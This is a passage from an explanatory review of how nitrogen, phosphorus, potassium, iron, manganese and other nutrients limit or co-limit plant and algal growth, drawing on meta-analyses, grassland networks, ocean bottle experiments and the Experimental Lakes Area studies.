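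Definitions have also changed as later researchers borrowed them. In *Co-limitation in northern hardwood forest ecosystems*, Fahey and colleagues (2025) cite Harpole and colleagues for a definition of independent co-limitation in which the response to both nutrients together is similar to the sum of the responses to each alone. Only 7 of the 65 cases that Harpole and colleagues called independent would meet that definition.

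### Thresholds, noise and untested nutrients

The counts depend heavily on the threshold. The third invented experiment, with 160 for nitrogen, 150 for phosphorus and 300 for both, shows independent co-limitation at a threshold of 38.5%. At 55%, only nitrogen passes when added alone, so the result is serial limitation. At 65%, neither nutrient passes when added alone, so the result is simultaneous co-limitation.

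Harpole and colleagues also got different results when they varied the threshold from a 1% to a 32-fold increase. As the threshold rose, they classified far fewer experiments as independently co-limited and more as simultaneously co-limited or unresponsive. The combined share of the two forms of co-limitation varied less, from about 40% of experiments at a threshold of 5% to about 25% at thresholds above 200%. In a few experiments, nitrogen and phosphorus together raised biomass more than 32-fold.

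Harpole and colleagues suggest that better experiments would detect more independent co-limitation, since a real gain of 25% does not currently count as a response. That is plausible, but with a low threshold, some chance differences also count as responses. All three log ratios use the same control, so if the unfertilized plots happen to do badly, every treatment looks beneficial. Even if fertilizer has no effect, the control will have the lowest of the four averages in a quarter of experiments, and with a threshold close to zero those experiments would look like independent co-limitation. Negative responses also became more common at low thresholds, which Harpole and colleagues attribute partly to sampling error.

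Most of the experiments tested only nitrogen and phosphorus. A pond short of iron will not respond to either, and a meadow short of nitrogen and potassium will appear limited by nitrogen alone. Harpole and colleagues therefore consider their count of co-limitation conservative. This is reasonable for co-limitation in general, but an untested nutrient could equally well be the single scarcest one in many of the 131 places without a response.

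Negative responses were more common than ecologists had assumed. In 73 experiments, at least one treatment reduced biomass below the control. Poisoning would explain few of these cases, because in 59 of them the loss from adding one nutrient disappeared when the other was added too. Harpole and colleagues think an excess of one nutrient may worsen the imbalance inside the plant. Competition with soil microbes is another possible explanation. *A plant–microbe interaction framework explaining nutrient effects on primary production* (Čapek, Manzoni and colleagues, 2018) accounts for gains and losses in 51 factorial experiments by comparing the ratios of nitrogen to phosphorus that plants and microbes need. If microbes are short of the added nutrient, they can grow and take more of the other one from the soil, leaving less for the plants. The strict law doesn't allow for such losses, because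 it assumes that adding one nutrient doesn't affect the supply of another.

### Nutrient ratios in the surroundings

If co-limitation comes from balanced supplies, it should be most common where the surroundings contain nitrogen and phosphorus in roughly the proportions that plants need. Harpole and colleagues tested this in the 115 experiments with the necessary measurements and found that the ratio of total nitrogen to total phosphorus did not predict the type of limitation. It also did not separate co-limitation from serial and single limitation in a smaller set of 75.

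The most likely reason is that the totals include forms of the nutrients that plants and algae cannot use. Soil, for example, may hold a lot of phosphorus in minerals that roots cannot dissolve. The balanced ratio also varies between species, so no single ratio is balanced for every community. For the alga *Scenedesmus*, it is nearly twice the marine average. A modest effect could also have gone undetected because there were only 115 experiments.

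Co-limitation was more common where total nitrogen and total phosphorus were both low, while serial or single limitation was more common where they were higher. Independent co-limitation appeared more often in longer experiments, perhaps because the mix of species had time to change.

Nutrient concentrations inside the plants are another kind of evidence. If nitrogen alone limits growth, adding it should produce more tissue from the same phosphorus and so dilute the phosphorus, while adding phosphorus should not change the nitrogen concentration. In *Signatures of nutrient limitation and co-limitation*, Bracken, Hillebrand and colleagues (2015) looked for this dilution in 118 experiments. They found it only in the sea, where adding nitrogen lowered the phosphorus concentration. Across all experiments, adding phosphorus raised the nitrogen concentration.

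Bracken and colleagues read this as evidence against single-nutrient limitation. It is suggestive at best, because they had also predicted that each addition would usually dilute the other nutrient in communities where different species lack different nutrients, and that did not happen either. The rise in nitrogen is consistent with a closer link between the two nutrients, such as phosphorus helping organisms that take nitrogen gas from the air. But averages over many sites can hide dilution at some of them, just as averages of growth can hide single limitation.

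### Synergy and antagonism on different scales

Allgeier, Rosemond and Layman (2011) reached a different conclusion in *The frequency and magnitude of non‐additive responses to multiple nutrient enrichment*, which analysed 653 experiments from the database of Elser and colleagues. They found that antagonistic responses were more common than synergistic ones, although the average response was still synergistic because the synergistic responses were generally larger. Antagonism dominated on land and in the Arctic, while synergy was frequent in fresh water and at temperate latitudes.

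Harpole and colleagues replied that the result depends on the scale of measurement. Allgeier and colleagues had worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose nitrogen alone raises biomass from 100 to 160, phosphorus alone raises it to 150, and both together raise it to 225. The combined gain of 125 is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 60 and 50, so the response is synergistic. On a natural log scale, the combined effect of 0.81 is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, 0.47 and 0.41, so the same response is antagonistic.

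Both scales are valid. Adding up gains is useful for estimating how much more algae a lake will produce, and logarithms are useful when each nutrient is expected to raise growth by a fixed percentage. Harpole and colleagues have the stronger argument on co-limitation, however, because each nutrient in the example increases growth by well over 38.5% on its own, which shows independent co-limitation on both scales.

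Antagonism is harder to reconcile with a strict minimum than synergy is. Under the law, at most one nutrient raises growth when added alone, and adding both raises it at least as much, so the combined effect can never be smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with or without logarithms. But this holds only where the same nutrient limits the whole plot. Suppose half of a meadow lacks nitrogen, half lacks phosphorus, and the right nutrient doubles growth in each half. The harvest is then 100 with neither nutrient, 150 with either one alone, and 200 with both. The gains add up exactly, but on a log scale the two separate gains of 0.41 add up to more than the combined gain of 0.69, so the meadow appears antagonistic. Some of the antagonism that Allgeier and colleagues counted could therefore come from patchy ground or mixed communities in which every part follows the law.

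### The Nutrient Network grasslands

A meta-analysis combines experiments with different doses, durations and measurements. Its coverage also depends on where researchers tend to work, and only 16% of the experiments that Elser and colleagues pooled were on land. In the Nutrient Network, ecologists instead run the same experiment in grasslands around the world. *A decade of insights into grassland ecosystem responses to global environmental change* (Borer, Grace and colleagues, 2017) reports that nearly 80 sites had joined the experiment, from arctic and desert grassland to tropical savannah and salt marsh.

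At each site, researchers test nitrogen, phosphorus, and a mix of potassium and micronutrients in all eight combinations, from none to all three. The main analysis of what limits growth covered 42 sites on five continents, where researchers fertilized every year and measured growth for three to five years. Fertilizer increased growth at 74% of the sites. Some form of co-limitation occurred at 69%, and potassium and micronutrients were involved at more than half.

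These figures are stronger evidence than the older experiments that several nutrients matter, because every site had the same treatments and nobody had chosen the nutrients to suit the site. However, "some form of co-limitation" is probably broader than strict co-limitation, so the 69% is not directly comparable with the 28% of Harpole and colleagues. Testing three fertilizers instead of two also makes it more likely that some combination will produce a response. The potassium was always added with micronutrients, so a response to the mixture does not show which ingredient was scarce.

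At 26% of the sites, none of the fertilizers increased growth, which Borer and colleagues call surprising. Those grasslands may have been short of water or something else the fertilizers did not supply.

Another grassland trial of the same three fertilizers shows how much the result can depend on the measure used. According to *Dominant Species Drive Biomass and Diversity Responses to Nutrient Inputs*, nitrogen increased growth by 15% over five years, phosphorus by 6%, and both together by 33%. The paper calls this synergistic co-limitation because the combined increase was larger than the sum of the separate increases, 21%. By the threshold of Harpole and colleagues, the meadow did not respond to any treatment. Yet growth of the forbs, the broad-leaved herbs that made up most of the vegetation, increased by only about 10% with either nutrient alone and by 76% with both, which would count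 as simultaneous co-limitation. Nitrogen with potassium and micronutrients helped the forbs about as much as nitrogen with phosphorus, so phosphorus was not the only addition that could strengthen nitrogen's effect.

More than two nutrients can also limit growth one after another. In a 13-year grassland experiment, growth increased most when nitrogen was added together with phosphorus, potassium and micronutrients. *Alleviation of nutrient co-limitation increases grassland biomass production, but not carbon storage* (2025) interprets this as serial limitation, which is consistent with Liebig's law.

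### Potassium

Apart from nitrogen and phosphorus, potassium is the most studied nutrient on land. Chen, Fang and colleagues pooled 144 field experiments with potassium in *A meta-analysis highlights globally widespread potassium limitation in terrestrial ecosystems*. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) then combined 2,877 observations covering all three nutrients in *Nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium co-limitation in terrestrial ecosystems*. The table compares the average gains in aboveground growth from combined additions with the sums of the gains from each nutrient alone.

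| Fertilizer | Average gain | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 30.8% | – |
| Phosphorus | 15.3% | – |
| Potassium | 12.3% | – |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Nitrogen and potassium | 36.5% | 43.1% |
| Phosphorus and potassium | 21.1% | 27.6% |
| All three | 78.7% | 58.4% |

Nitrogen and phosphorus were the only synergistic pair. Fang and colleagues describe the other pairs as mostly additive and conclude that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium widely co-limit plants on land. As with the two lakes, the averages do not establish co-limitation, because some sites may lack only nitrogen and others only potassium.

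If plants usually run short of nitrogen and phosphorus before potassium, adding potassium should help more once they have plenty of both. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) expected to find this in *Alleviating Nitrogen and Phosphorus Limitation Does Not Amplify Potassium‐Induced Increase*. They compared plots that differed only in potassium and found that it raised aboveground growth by 10% on otherwise unfertilized plots, 5% on plots with nitrogen, 7% with phosphorus and 8% with both. These effects did not differ significantly.

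A roughly constant percentage gain from potassium fits the law of the minimum poorly. If the law held strictly, removing other shortages could never reduce the percentage gain, and should increase it wherever potassium was the next nutrient to run short. The Mitscherlich–Baule formula, in which each nutrient multiplies growth by its own factor, fits better. Liang and colleagues suggest that potassium can partly substitute for nitrogen or phosphorus, but plants do not build proteins or DNA from potassium, so any substitution would have to be indirect, for instance through better use of water. The gains are also small enough for side effects to matter, and some of the trials used potassium sulfate, which also supplies sulfur.

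### Iron and zinc in streams

Trials of nutrients beyond the main three are still scarce. In *Beyond N and P*, Bratt, Kazanski and colleagues (2017) found 68 studies that combined nitrogen, phosphorus and some other nutrient. The other nutrients often mattered as much as nitrogen and phosphorus, but only one study was marine.

Costello and colleagues tested whether metals, as well as nitrogen and phosphorus, limit the growth of algae in American streams. They fixed small cups to blocks on the stream bed. The cups leaked nutrients through porous glass disks, on which algae grew for about three or four weeks. The experiment compared 11 treatments, which supplied nitrogen, phosphorus and metals alone or in mixtures, with a control. Storms, vandals and shifting sediment ruined the experiment in 11 of the 52 streams.

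They classified the remaining streams with the thresholds of Harpole and colleagues. Among the 40 with chlorophyll measurements, nitrogen was limiting or co-limiting in 30, iron in 21, phosphorus in 20 and zinc in 13. Ecologists had assumed that streams get plenty of metals from rock and sediment. Independent co-limitation was the most common form for every combination of nutrients, whereas simultaneous co-limitation was more common in the older experiments. Combinations that included metals usually produced less than the sum of the gains from adding each nutrient alone, so testing only for synergy would have missed much of the co-limitation.

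This is some of the clearest field evidence against the law, though the numbers are probably somewhat inflated. Each treatment had at most five cups in a stream and sometimes only two, every comparison used the same few control cups, and with 11 treatments, some could easily appear to have an effect by chance. Field measurements of pigments also indicated that diatoms responded mostly to nitrogen and were co-limited in fewer than a tenth of the streams, while cyanobacteria often responded to several nutrients. Some of the co-limitation in the whole film may therefore come from groups of algae with different needs.

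Costello and colleagues could predict metal limitation better than nitrogen or phosphorus limitation. Iron was limiting or co-limiting in 14 of the 15 streams with more than 5.6 micrograms of dissolved phosphorus per litre and annual nitrogen deposition below 3.6 kg per hectare of catchment. It was limiting or co-limiting in only 2 of the 17 streams with low phosphorus and high nitrogen deposition. The concentration of iron in the water was not among the best predictors, probably because algae can use only some of the iron.

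## Nutrient additions to seawater

Algae in the open ocean should be more likely to run short of iron than algae in streams, which can run short even with rock and sediment all around them. Most of the ocean is far from land, and in oxygen-rich seawater iron forms compounds that barely dissolve. Schoffman and colleagues report that the concentration of iron in phytoplankton is ten thousand to a million times that in the surrounding water. Oceanographers therefore test the effects of adding iron as well as nitrogen and phosphorus, mostly in bottles aboard ship.

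### How a bottle experiment works

Researchers collect surface water with equipment that keeps out traces of metal and divide it among clean bottles. They add nutrients singly and in combination, usually with three bottles per treatment, and leave three untreated. After two to five days they measure chlorophyll. Experiments differ in length and in how much plankton the water held at the start, so Browning and Moore converted the results to a net growth rate:

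*μ* = ln(final chlorophyll/initial chlorophyll)/days

If chlorophyll quadruples in two days, the rate is ln(4)/2, or 0.69 per day.

The method works only if the bottles receive nothing but the intended nutrients. A speck of rust can supply enough iron to make the untreated bottles bloom, and zinc contaminates samples even more easily. The method also requires that losses to grazing, viruses and natural death change less than growth does. If fertilized plankton grow twice as fast but microscopic animals eat the surplus, chlorophyll stays level and the nutrient appears not to matter. The method can also overstate a nutrient's effect, because bottles tend to leave out the larger grazers that might have held back a bloom.

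### A single primary limit in most places

Browning and Moore collected 159 assessments of nutrient limitation from around the world. They call a nutrient "primary limiting" if it raises chlorophyll when added alone. Nitrogen was primary limiting in 39% of the experiments and iron in 32%. Another 9% showed simultaneous co-limitation by the two. The remaining fifth included experiments at sites short of other nutrients and at sites where no added nutrient raised chlorophyll.

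Browning and Moore conclude that surface waters are often close to co-limitation, although these figures seem to support the law of the minimum well, with one scarce nutrient in most places. The two are compatible because many of the places with a primary limit showed serial limitation, in which a second nutrient ran short once the plankton had enough of the first. An experiment that tested only the first nutrient would not detect this second limit.

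Some form of co-limitation or serial limitation appeared in 43% of the experiments. That is probably an underestimate, since many experiments could not have detected it. For example, most of those in the Southern Ocean added only iron. But the serial cases are only loosely "close to co-limitation", because a large dose of nitrogen can make iron run out within days even if the water originally held several times as much iron as the plankton needed.

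### Growth with one, two and three nutrients

Browning and Moore also compared 765 growth rates by the number of nutrients added to the bottle. The last column converts each mean rate into growth over two days.

| Nutrients added | Mean net growth per day | Standard deviation | Chlorophyll after two days, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.5 times |
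| 2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4.3 times |

On average, growth clearly increased with the number of nutrients added, but that number predicts single results poorly. It explains 21% of the variation in growth (*R*² = 0.21), and the standard deviations are large enough that many bottles with one added nutrient had more growth than bottles with three.

Part of the trend comes from temperature. Warm-water plankton can grow faster, and researchers had tested more combinations of nutrients in warm water. Browning and Moore corrected for this by dividing each growth rate by the maximum expected at that temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

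*μ*max = 0.59e^(0.0633*T*)

The maximum growth rate is 0.59 per day at 0 °C and about 2.9 per day at 25 °C, so growth of 0.4 per day is 68% of the maximum in freezing water but only 14% in tropical water. After the correction, *R*² fell to 0.15. The trend remained statistically significant, but bottles from the same experiment share the same water, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Averages like these could also arise without any co-limitation, as with the pooled experiments on nitrogen and phosphorus. If half of the ocean lacked only nitrogen and half only iron, single additions would average about 0.23 per day, midway between 0.03 for the wrong nutrient and 0.42 for the right one, and close to the 0.20 in the table. Comparisons between treatments of the same water are better evidence, and in these Browning and Moore also found that several nutrients frequently produced more growth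 than one.

### Between the gyres and the upwellings

Nitrogen-iron co-limitation occurs mostly in the zones between subtropical gyres and upwelling regions, with serial limitation on either side of these zones. Subtropical gyres are large, slowly rotating regions where a warm surface layer floats on colder water and blocks the supply of nitrate from below. Airborne dust still brings some iron, so nitrogen runs out first. In upwelling regions, deep water rises with plenty of nitrate but little iron, so iron runs out first unless dust or nearby land supplies more.

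*Persistent equatorial Pacific iron limitation under ENSO forcing* reports the same change along a 5,000 km route across the tropical Pacific. Adding iron raised chlorophyll where nitrate was high, and adding nitrogen raised it slightly where nitrate was low. Proteins that the cyanobacterium *Prochlorococcus* makes when short of nitrogen were also more abundant at the low-nitrate sites.

Browning and colleagues documented the transition in the most detail, on a cruise in the south-east Atlantic. In December 2015 they ran 11 experiments between the fertile Benguela upwelling, off south-western Africa, and the South Atlantic gyre. Away from the coast they tested nitrogen, iron and cobalt in all eight combinations, plus a mixture of nitrogen, iron and vitamin B12, which contains cobalt. The results after 48 hours were as follows.

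| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| Coastal water with ample nutrients | 2 |
| Nitrogen alone raised chlorophyll, and iron added nothing clear | 2 |
| Serial limitation, with nitrogen first at two sites and iron first at one | 3 |
| Only nitrogen and iron together raised chlorophyll significantly | 4 |

At three of the four co-limited sites, the combination raised chlorophyll to 21 to 38 times the level in untreated bottles. Also adding cobalt or vitamin B12 increased chlorophyll another two- to threefold at three sites, so a third nutrient was close to limiting growth there.

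Fluorescence measurements support the idea that the two supplies were nearly balanced. Cells fluoresce by releasing some of the light they absorb, and the pattern of this light indicates how efficiently they photosynthesize. At most of the co-limited sites, efficiency started fairly high, and adding nitrogen without iron lowered it, which is a typical sign of iron stress. The added nitrogen had evidently left the cells short of iron, even though chlorophyll hardly changed. The form of nitrogen may matter, because Schoffman and colleagues put the iron requirement of algae about 1.8 times higher on nitrate than on ammonium.

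The huge increases in chlorophyll came mainly from diatoms, whose share of the total at one site rose from a few percent to about three quarters. The small cyanobacteria that were common at the start mostly did not multiply, but they often contained more pigment. This suggests that the nutrients helped them while grazers or faster-growing diatoms kept their numbers down. The experiment is therefore more reliable evidence of what the water lacks for a diatom bloom than of what limits the cells already there.

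All of this is consistent with the law of the minimum. Browning and colleagues reproduced the growth in the bottles fairly well (*R*² = 0.75) with a simple model that assumed an average composition for all phytoplankton. They used both a strict minimum and a version that multiplies the effects of the nutrients, so the experiments do not show which version is correct.

It is uncertain how much of the ocean behaves like those four sites. A global model put about 2% of the surface in the range of nitrogen-to-iron ratios where Browning and colleagues had found co-limitation, and another 12% in the range for serial limitation. Measurements at sea suggested that co-limitation could be about four times as common as in the model. Browning's team suspects that the model switches too abruptly between nitrogen and iron limitation because its plankton are too uniform. Human activity may also be moving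 the boundary between the two. *Anthropogenic iron alters the spring phytoplankton bloom* (2025) concerns iron pollution in one such transition zone, in the North Pacific.

### Phosphorus in second place

Phosphorus was not the primary limit in any of the experiments that Browning and Moore compiled, and growth with phosphorus alone averaged −0.02 per day. It was a secondary or joint limit in the Mediterranean and in parts of the subtropical North Atlantic and North Pacific. Dust supplies iron there to microbes that take nitrogen from the air, and these microbes use up the remaining phosphorus. Phosphorus may still control the ocean's productivity over periods too long for bottle experiments to test.

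Results vary more in coastal waters. *Serial nitrogen-phosphate co-limitation controls the primary productivity in the transitional waters* (2025) reports that nitrogen was the first limiting nutrient and phosphate the second in an incubation near an island in the northern South China Sea. *Rapid change of limiting nutrient in the Gulf of Bothnia* (2026), which covers the brackish northern arm of the Baltic, reports that phosphorus produced the largest increases in chlorophyll at the northern stations, while silicon never increased it. Nitrogen alone also produced a slight increase at those stations, which is weak evidence of independent co-limitation.

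### Manganese, copper and iron

Phytoplankton need manganese to split water during photosynthesis. It is scarce in the Southern Ocean, where little dust falls and the water rising from the deep contains hardly any. *Manganese co-limitation of phytoplankton growth and major nutrient drawdown* (Browning, Achterberg and colleagues, 2021) reports ten experiments across Drake Passage, between South America and Antarctica. Iron limited growth near the continental shelves, except at one site beside an island where the water had plenty of both metals. In the middle of the passage, phytoplankton at one site needed iron and manganese together. At two others, adding manganese alone increased growth more than adding iron alone, and adding both increased it further.

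At those two sites, iron alone also raised chlorophyll slightly but significantly. This is independent co-limitation, but Browning and colleagues suggest it may come from a mixture of species, some short of iron and others short of manganese. The metals may also partly replace each other in an enzyme, as in the diatom cultures that were short of both.

Schoffman and colleagues describe a similar result from experiments in the Bering Sea, where iron increased growth the most, copper also increased it significantly, and the two together had a synergistic effect. One possible reason is that many algae need copper to take up iron. Limitation by nitrogen and iron is usually single, serial or simultaneous, all of which Liebig's law permits. The clearer exceptions at sea involve pairs of metals with closely linked functions in the cell.

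Total chlorophyll can also hide co-limitation. *Iron and manganese co-limit the growth of two phytoplankton groups* (2022), by Balaguer, Koch and colleagues, reports nutrient additions at two other locations in Drake Passage. Total chlorophyll suggested that iron was the main limit, but cell counts showed that iron and manganese co-limited an important group of phytoplankton.

The extent of manganese limitation is still unclear. Hawco, Tagliabue and Twining (2022), in *Manganese Limitation of Phytoplankton Physiology and Productivity in the Southern Ocean*, use a global model to calculate that a lack of manganese keeps phytoplankton below their maximum growth rate in over half of the Southern Ocean. This condition is broader than limitation in a bottle experiment, because cells can be short of manganese while iron limits their growth more. Manganese limitation also depends on the season.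 *Phytoplankton responses to dust addition in the Fe–Mn co-limited eastern Pacific sub-Antarctic* describes a bloom during which dissolved manganese fell while iron stayed low. As of February 2026, *Deep Proteomic Profiles of the Antarctic Diatom Fragilariopsis Cylindrus* still describes low iron as the limit in much of the Southern Ocean, and manganese as a limit or co-limit in some locations.

Only certain bacteria and archaea can make vitamin B12, and about half of algal species with complex cells need it. Bannon, Rapp and Bertrand (2022), in *Community Interaction Co-limitation*, point out that a shortage of cobalt or iron among the bacteria can leave the algae short of the vitamin. Adding one of these metals to a bottle of seawater may therefore increase the supply of B12 as well.

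### Forecasting the limiting nutrient from the water

Bottle experiments are slow, so oceanographers would like to predict the limiting nutrient from the water's chemistry. Browning and Moore used the same kind of calculation as Saito and colleagues, dividing each nutrient's concentration in the water by its average amount in phytoplankton and taking the nutrient with the lowest result as limiting. They assumed that for every phosphorus atom, cells contain 16 atoms of nitrogen, 0.0075 of iron, 0.0028 of manganese, 0.0008 of zinc and 0.00019 of cobalt.

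Suppose a litre of seawater contains 0.1 micromoles of nitrate, 0.05 of phosphate and 0.0001 of iron. Phytoplankton need nitrogen, phosphorus and iron in a ratio of about 16:1:0.0075, and dividing each amount by its part of the ratio gives 0.006 for nitrogen, 0.05 for phosphorus and 0.013 for iron. Nitrogen has the lowest value, so it should limit growth first, followed by iron once the nitrogen supply has roughly doubled.

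The forecast matched the experiments in 103 of 140 cases (73.6%). In another 15.7%, two nutrients were co-limiting and the forecast had named one of them, and in 9.3% no added nutrient helped. The forecast named the wrong nutrient in only one case, and in one other, nobody had measured the nutrient that turned out to be limiting. The method is thus very good at identifying a single limiting nutrient, but cannot tell when there are two or none. The task is easier than it sounds, because nearly all the single limits were nitrogen or iron, and water with plenty of leftover nitrate is unlikely to be short of nitrogen.

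For iron and manganese, Browning and colleagues used the same idea in Drake Passage. They subtracted the manganese that plankton would need to use up all the iron from the manganese in the water:

Mn* = Mn − Fe/2.67

Mn* was between 0.16 and 0.31 nanomoles per litre at the iron-limited sites and between −0.02 and 0.04 where manganese was limiting or co-limiting. Water that has recently been in contact with the shelf contains a lot of both metals, but it loses iron faster at first, which leaves a surplus of manganese. The surplus disappears only after years away from land.

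Nutrient concentrations are a less reliable guide to what limits growth near co-limitation, because they measure what plankton have left behind, while growth depends on the rate of supply. In the western subtropical North Pacific, nitrate was almost undetectable at a series of sites, yet plankton at some sites needed only nitrogen, while those at others needed both nitrogen and iron. At the co-limited sites, winds had drawn nitrate-rich water closer to the surface, so the plankton received more nitrogen and used up more iron. Conditions can also change quickly. *Short-term acidification promotes diverse iron acquisition and conservation mechanisms in upwelling-associated phytoplankton* describes water in which depleted nitrate seemed to rule out iron limitation. Researchers followed the water with a drifting buoy and tested it again a day later, when chlorophyll rose only if they added iron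 and nitrate together.

*Prochlorococcus* in the subtropical North Atlantic carries many genes for coping with scarce phosphorus, but bottle experiments there show that nitrogen limits growth first. Browning and Moore suggest that these adaptations may explain the result, since cells that are good at obtaining phosphorus are less likely to be limited by it. The two nutrients may also interact inside the cell. *Nitrogen status exerts dynamic control over phosphorus sensing and acquisition via PSR1* (2025) reports that diatoms short of both adjust how they obtain phosphorus according to their nitrogen supply.

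### Iron additions in the open sea

Oceanographers have also added iron directly to patches of sea several kilometres across, where plankton face natural light, mixing and grazers of every size. Boyd, Jickells and colleagues, in *Mesoscale iron enrichment experiments 1993-2005* (2007), reviewed 12 of these experiments and concluded that iron limits production in a third of the world ocean. The experiments covered the three main regions with plenty of nitrate but few plankton: the equatorial Pacific, the Southern Ocean and the subarctic Pacific.

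In all ten large additions in Browning and Moore's database, iron increased chlorophyll, photosynthesis or both, which agrees with the bottle experiments. This agreement makes it unlikely that iron limitation is an artefact of enclosing plankton without their larger predators. However, the large additions were made in iron-poor water, so they do not validate every bottle result, and they had no replicates. Boyd and colleagues warn against extrapolating some of the findings to whole regions and seasons, because dust and upwelling deliver iron differently than a ship does.

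Nearly all these experiments added only iron, so they could show that iron was limiting but not whether adding a second nutrient would have increased the bloom. An exception was FeeP, which Boyd describes in a later review as a joint addition of phosphate and iron in the nutrient-poor North Atlantic. But FeeP did not add nitrogen, which is usually the primary limiting nutrient in such waters.

Interest in large additions has revived because growing plankton take up carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks. In September 2026 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution announced an international coalition with common standards for such research (*New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research*). The bottle experiments in Drake Passage suggest that where manganese is already scarce, adding iron alone would produce a smaller bloom than the leftover nitrate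 could support.

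## Whole-lake and decades-long experiments

Phosphorus alone never raised growth much in the bottle experiments at sea, but those experiments lasted only a few days. Over years, new species move in, sediments take up or release nutrients, gases enter the water from the air, and organisms put more effort into obtaining whatever is scarce. A nutrient that raises growth this week may make no difference after ten years. Ecologists distinguish the proximate limiting nutrient, which raises growth now, from the ultimate one, which sets productivity over years or longer, after the system has adjusted.

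### Nitrogen now, phosphorus later

Some cyanobacteria can fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into forms that cells can use. The air holds a practically unlimited supply of nitrogen but almost no phosphorus. The oceanographer Alfred Redfield proposed that plankton use fixation to bring the ocean's nitrogen and phosphorus to a ratio of about 16 to 1. Berggren, Sponseller and colleagues (2015) explain in *Toward an ecologically meaningful view of resource stoichiometry in DOM-dominated aquatic systems* that this made phosphorus a candidate for the main limit over long periods.

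In 1999 Toby Tyrrell turned the idea into a model of the ocean with two groups of phytoplankton. Fixers need no nitrate but grow a little more slowly than ordinary phytoplankton. A simplified version with made-up rates is enough to show how the model works. Let *n* and *p* be the fractions of maximum growth that the nitrate and phosphate in the water allow. Ordinary phytoplankton follow the law of the minimum, and fixers depend only on phosphate:

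*μ*ordinary = 0.5 × min(*n*, *p*)

*μ*fixers = 0.4 × *p*

Both groups lose 0.2 of their number per day to death and grazing. In a steady state, each group's growth equals its losses, so for the fixers *p* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. That much phosphate would let ordinary phytoplankton grow at 0.25 per day, which is more than they lose, so nitrate must be limiting them, with *n* at 0.4. In a bottle of this water, extra nitrate raises their growth from 0.20 to 0.25 per day and extra phosphate doesn't change it, so nitrogen is the proximate limiting nutrient.

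The long-run result follows from the nutrient budget. Suppose rivers bring in 1 unit of phosphorus and 10 units of nitrogen a year, and dead plankton carry the two to the sea floor in a ratio of 1 to 16. Removing the 1 unit of phosphorus also removes 16 units of nitrogen, so the fixers have to supply the other 6. If rivers start to bring 12 units of nitrogen, ordinary phytoplankton multiply for a while and use up phosphate, which makes the fixers decline until they supply only 4 units, and total growth returns to its old level. If the phosphorus supply doubles instead, the fixers multiply until they supply 22 units, and total growth doubles. Phosphorus is therefore the ultimate limiting nutrient, although adding it to the bottle did not make most of the cells grow more.

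The argument fails if something else, such as a lack of iron, limits the nitrogen fixers. The fixers also have to make up for denitrification, in which bacteria turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas. The ocean takes thousands of years to adjust, so nobody can test the model there by experiment, but a small lake responds within years.

### The divided lake

Researchers began fertilizing whole lakes in the Experimental Lakes Area of north-western Ontario in June 1969. They started with Lake 227, to find out whether a shortage of carbon could prevent eutrophication, the overgrowth of algae in polluted water. The lake suited the test because it held only 2 to 3% as much dissolved inorganic carbon as the lower Great Lakes. Bottle tests indicated that carbon limited photosynthesis. However, *Eutrophication and Recovery in Experimental Lakes* (Schindler, 1974) reported that the lake turned thick and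 green with algae within weeks of the first doses of nitrogen and phosphorus. Algae reached up to 100 times their level in unfertilized lakes nearby. The lake had taken in carbon dioxide from the air, which could not happen in a closed bottle.

In 1973 David Schindler's team divided Lake 226 at its narrow middle with a vinyl curtain sealed into the sediment. Both halves got 3.16 g of nitrogen and 6.05 g of carbon per square metre a year, in weekly doses, and the north-east half also got 0.59 g of phosphorus. By early September a bloom of cyanobacteria covered the half with phosphorus. The other half still had about as many algae as before, mostly diatoms. An aerial photograph of the two halves helped persuade governments to restrict phosphorus.

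The contrast was smaller over the whole experiment than in that first summer. *Phytoplankton Community Responses to Nutrient Addition in Lake 226, Experimental Lakes Area* (Findlay and Kasian, 1987) reports that over eight years, average phytoplankton biomass rose 4- to 8-fold with all three nutrients and 2- to 4-fold with only carbon and nitrogen. Schindler later attributed the smaller increase to phosphorus that leaked around the curtain and to more that washed into the lake because of a forest fire. If he is right, a tighter curtain would have produced a larger contrast.

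Like the nutrient omission trials on crops, the Lake 226 experiment showed that algae needed the added phosphorus, but not whether they also needed the added nitrogen, because no part of the lake got phosphorus without nitrogen. The Lake 304 experiment left the same question open. Researchers added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon to the lake in 1971 and 1972, then stopped adding only the phosphorus in 1973. Chlorophyll fell almost to its natural level within the year.

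### Lake 227 without nitrogen fertilizer

Researchers cut the nitrogen fertilizer added to Lake 227 by nearly two thirds in 1975 and stopped it in 1990, while keeping phosphorus roughly constant. Schindler, Hecky and colleagues analysed the results up to 2005 in *Eutrophication of lakes cannot be controlled by reducing nitrogen input* (2008).

| Period | Nitrogen added, kg per year | Phosphorus added, kg per year | Total nitrogen in surface water, micrograms per litre | Nitrogen fixation, g per square metre per year |
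|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1974 | 249–308 | 21–25 | 825 | Negligible |
| 1975–1989 | 110 | 20–24 | About 1,200 from 1978 | 0.5–0.6 by the late 1980s |
| 1990–2005 | 0 | 24–32 | Falling slowly to about 800 | About 2 in 2004–2005 |

Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria appeared within weeks of the first cut and came to dominate every July and August. Phytoplankton biomass averaged 9.3 g per cubic metre over the 37 years and did not differ significantly between the periods.

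Fixation did not replace the missing fertilizer every year. The lake covers 5 hectares, so the 110 kg that the researchers stopped adding in 1990 amounted to 2.2 g per square metre. Fixation came close to that in 2004 and 2005, but in the late 1990s it was only about 1 g. Nitrogen already in the lake made up the difference. Water stays in Lake 227 for about four years, long enough for dead algae to sink and for much of their nitrogen to return from the sediment and feed new algae.

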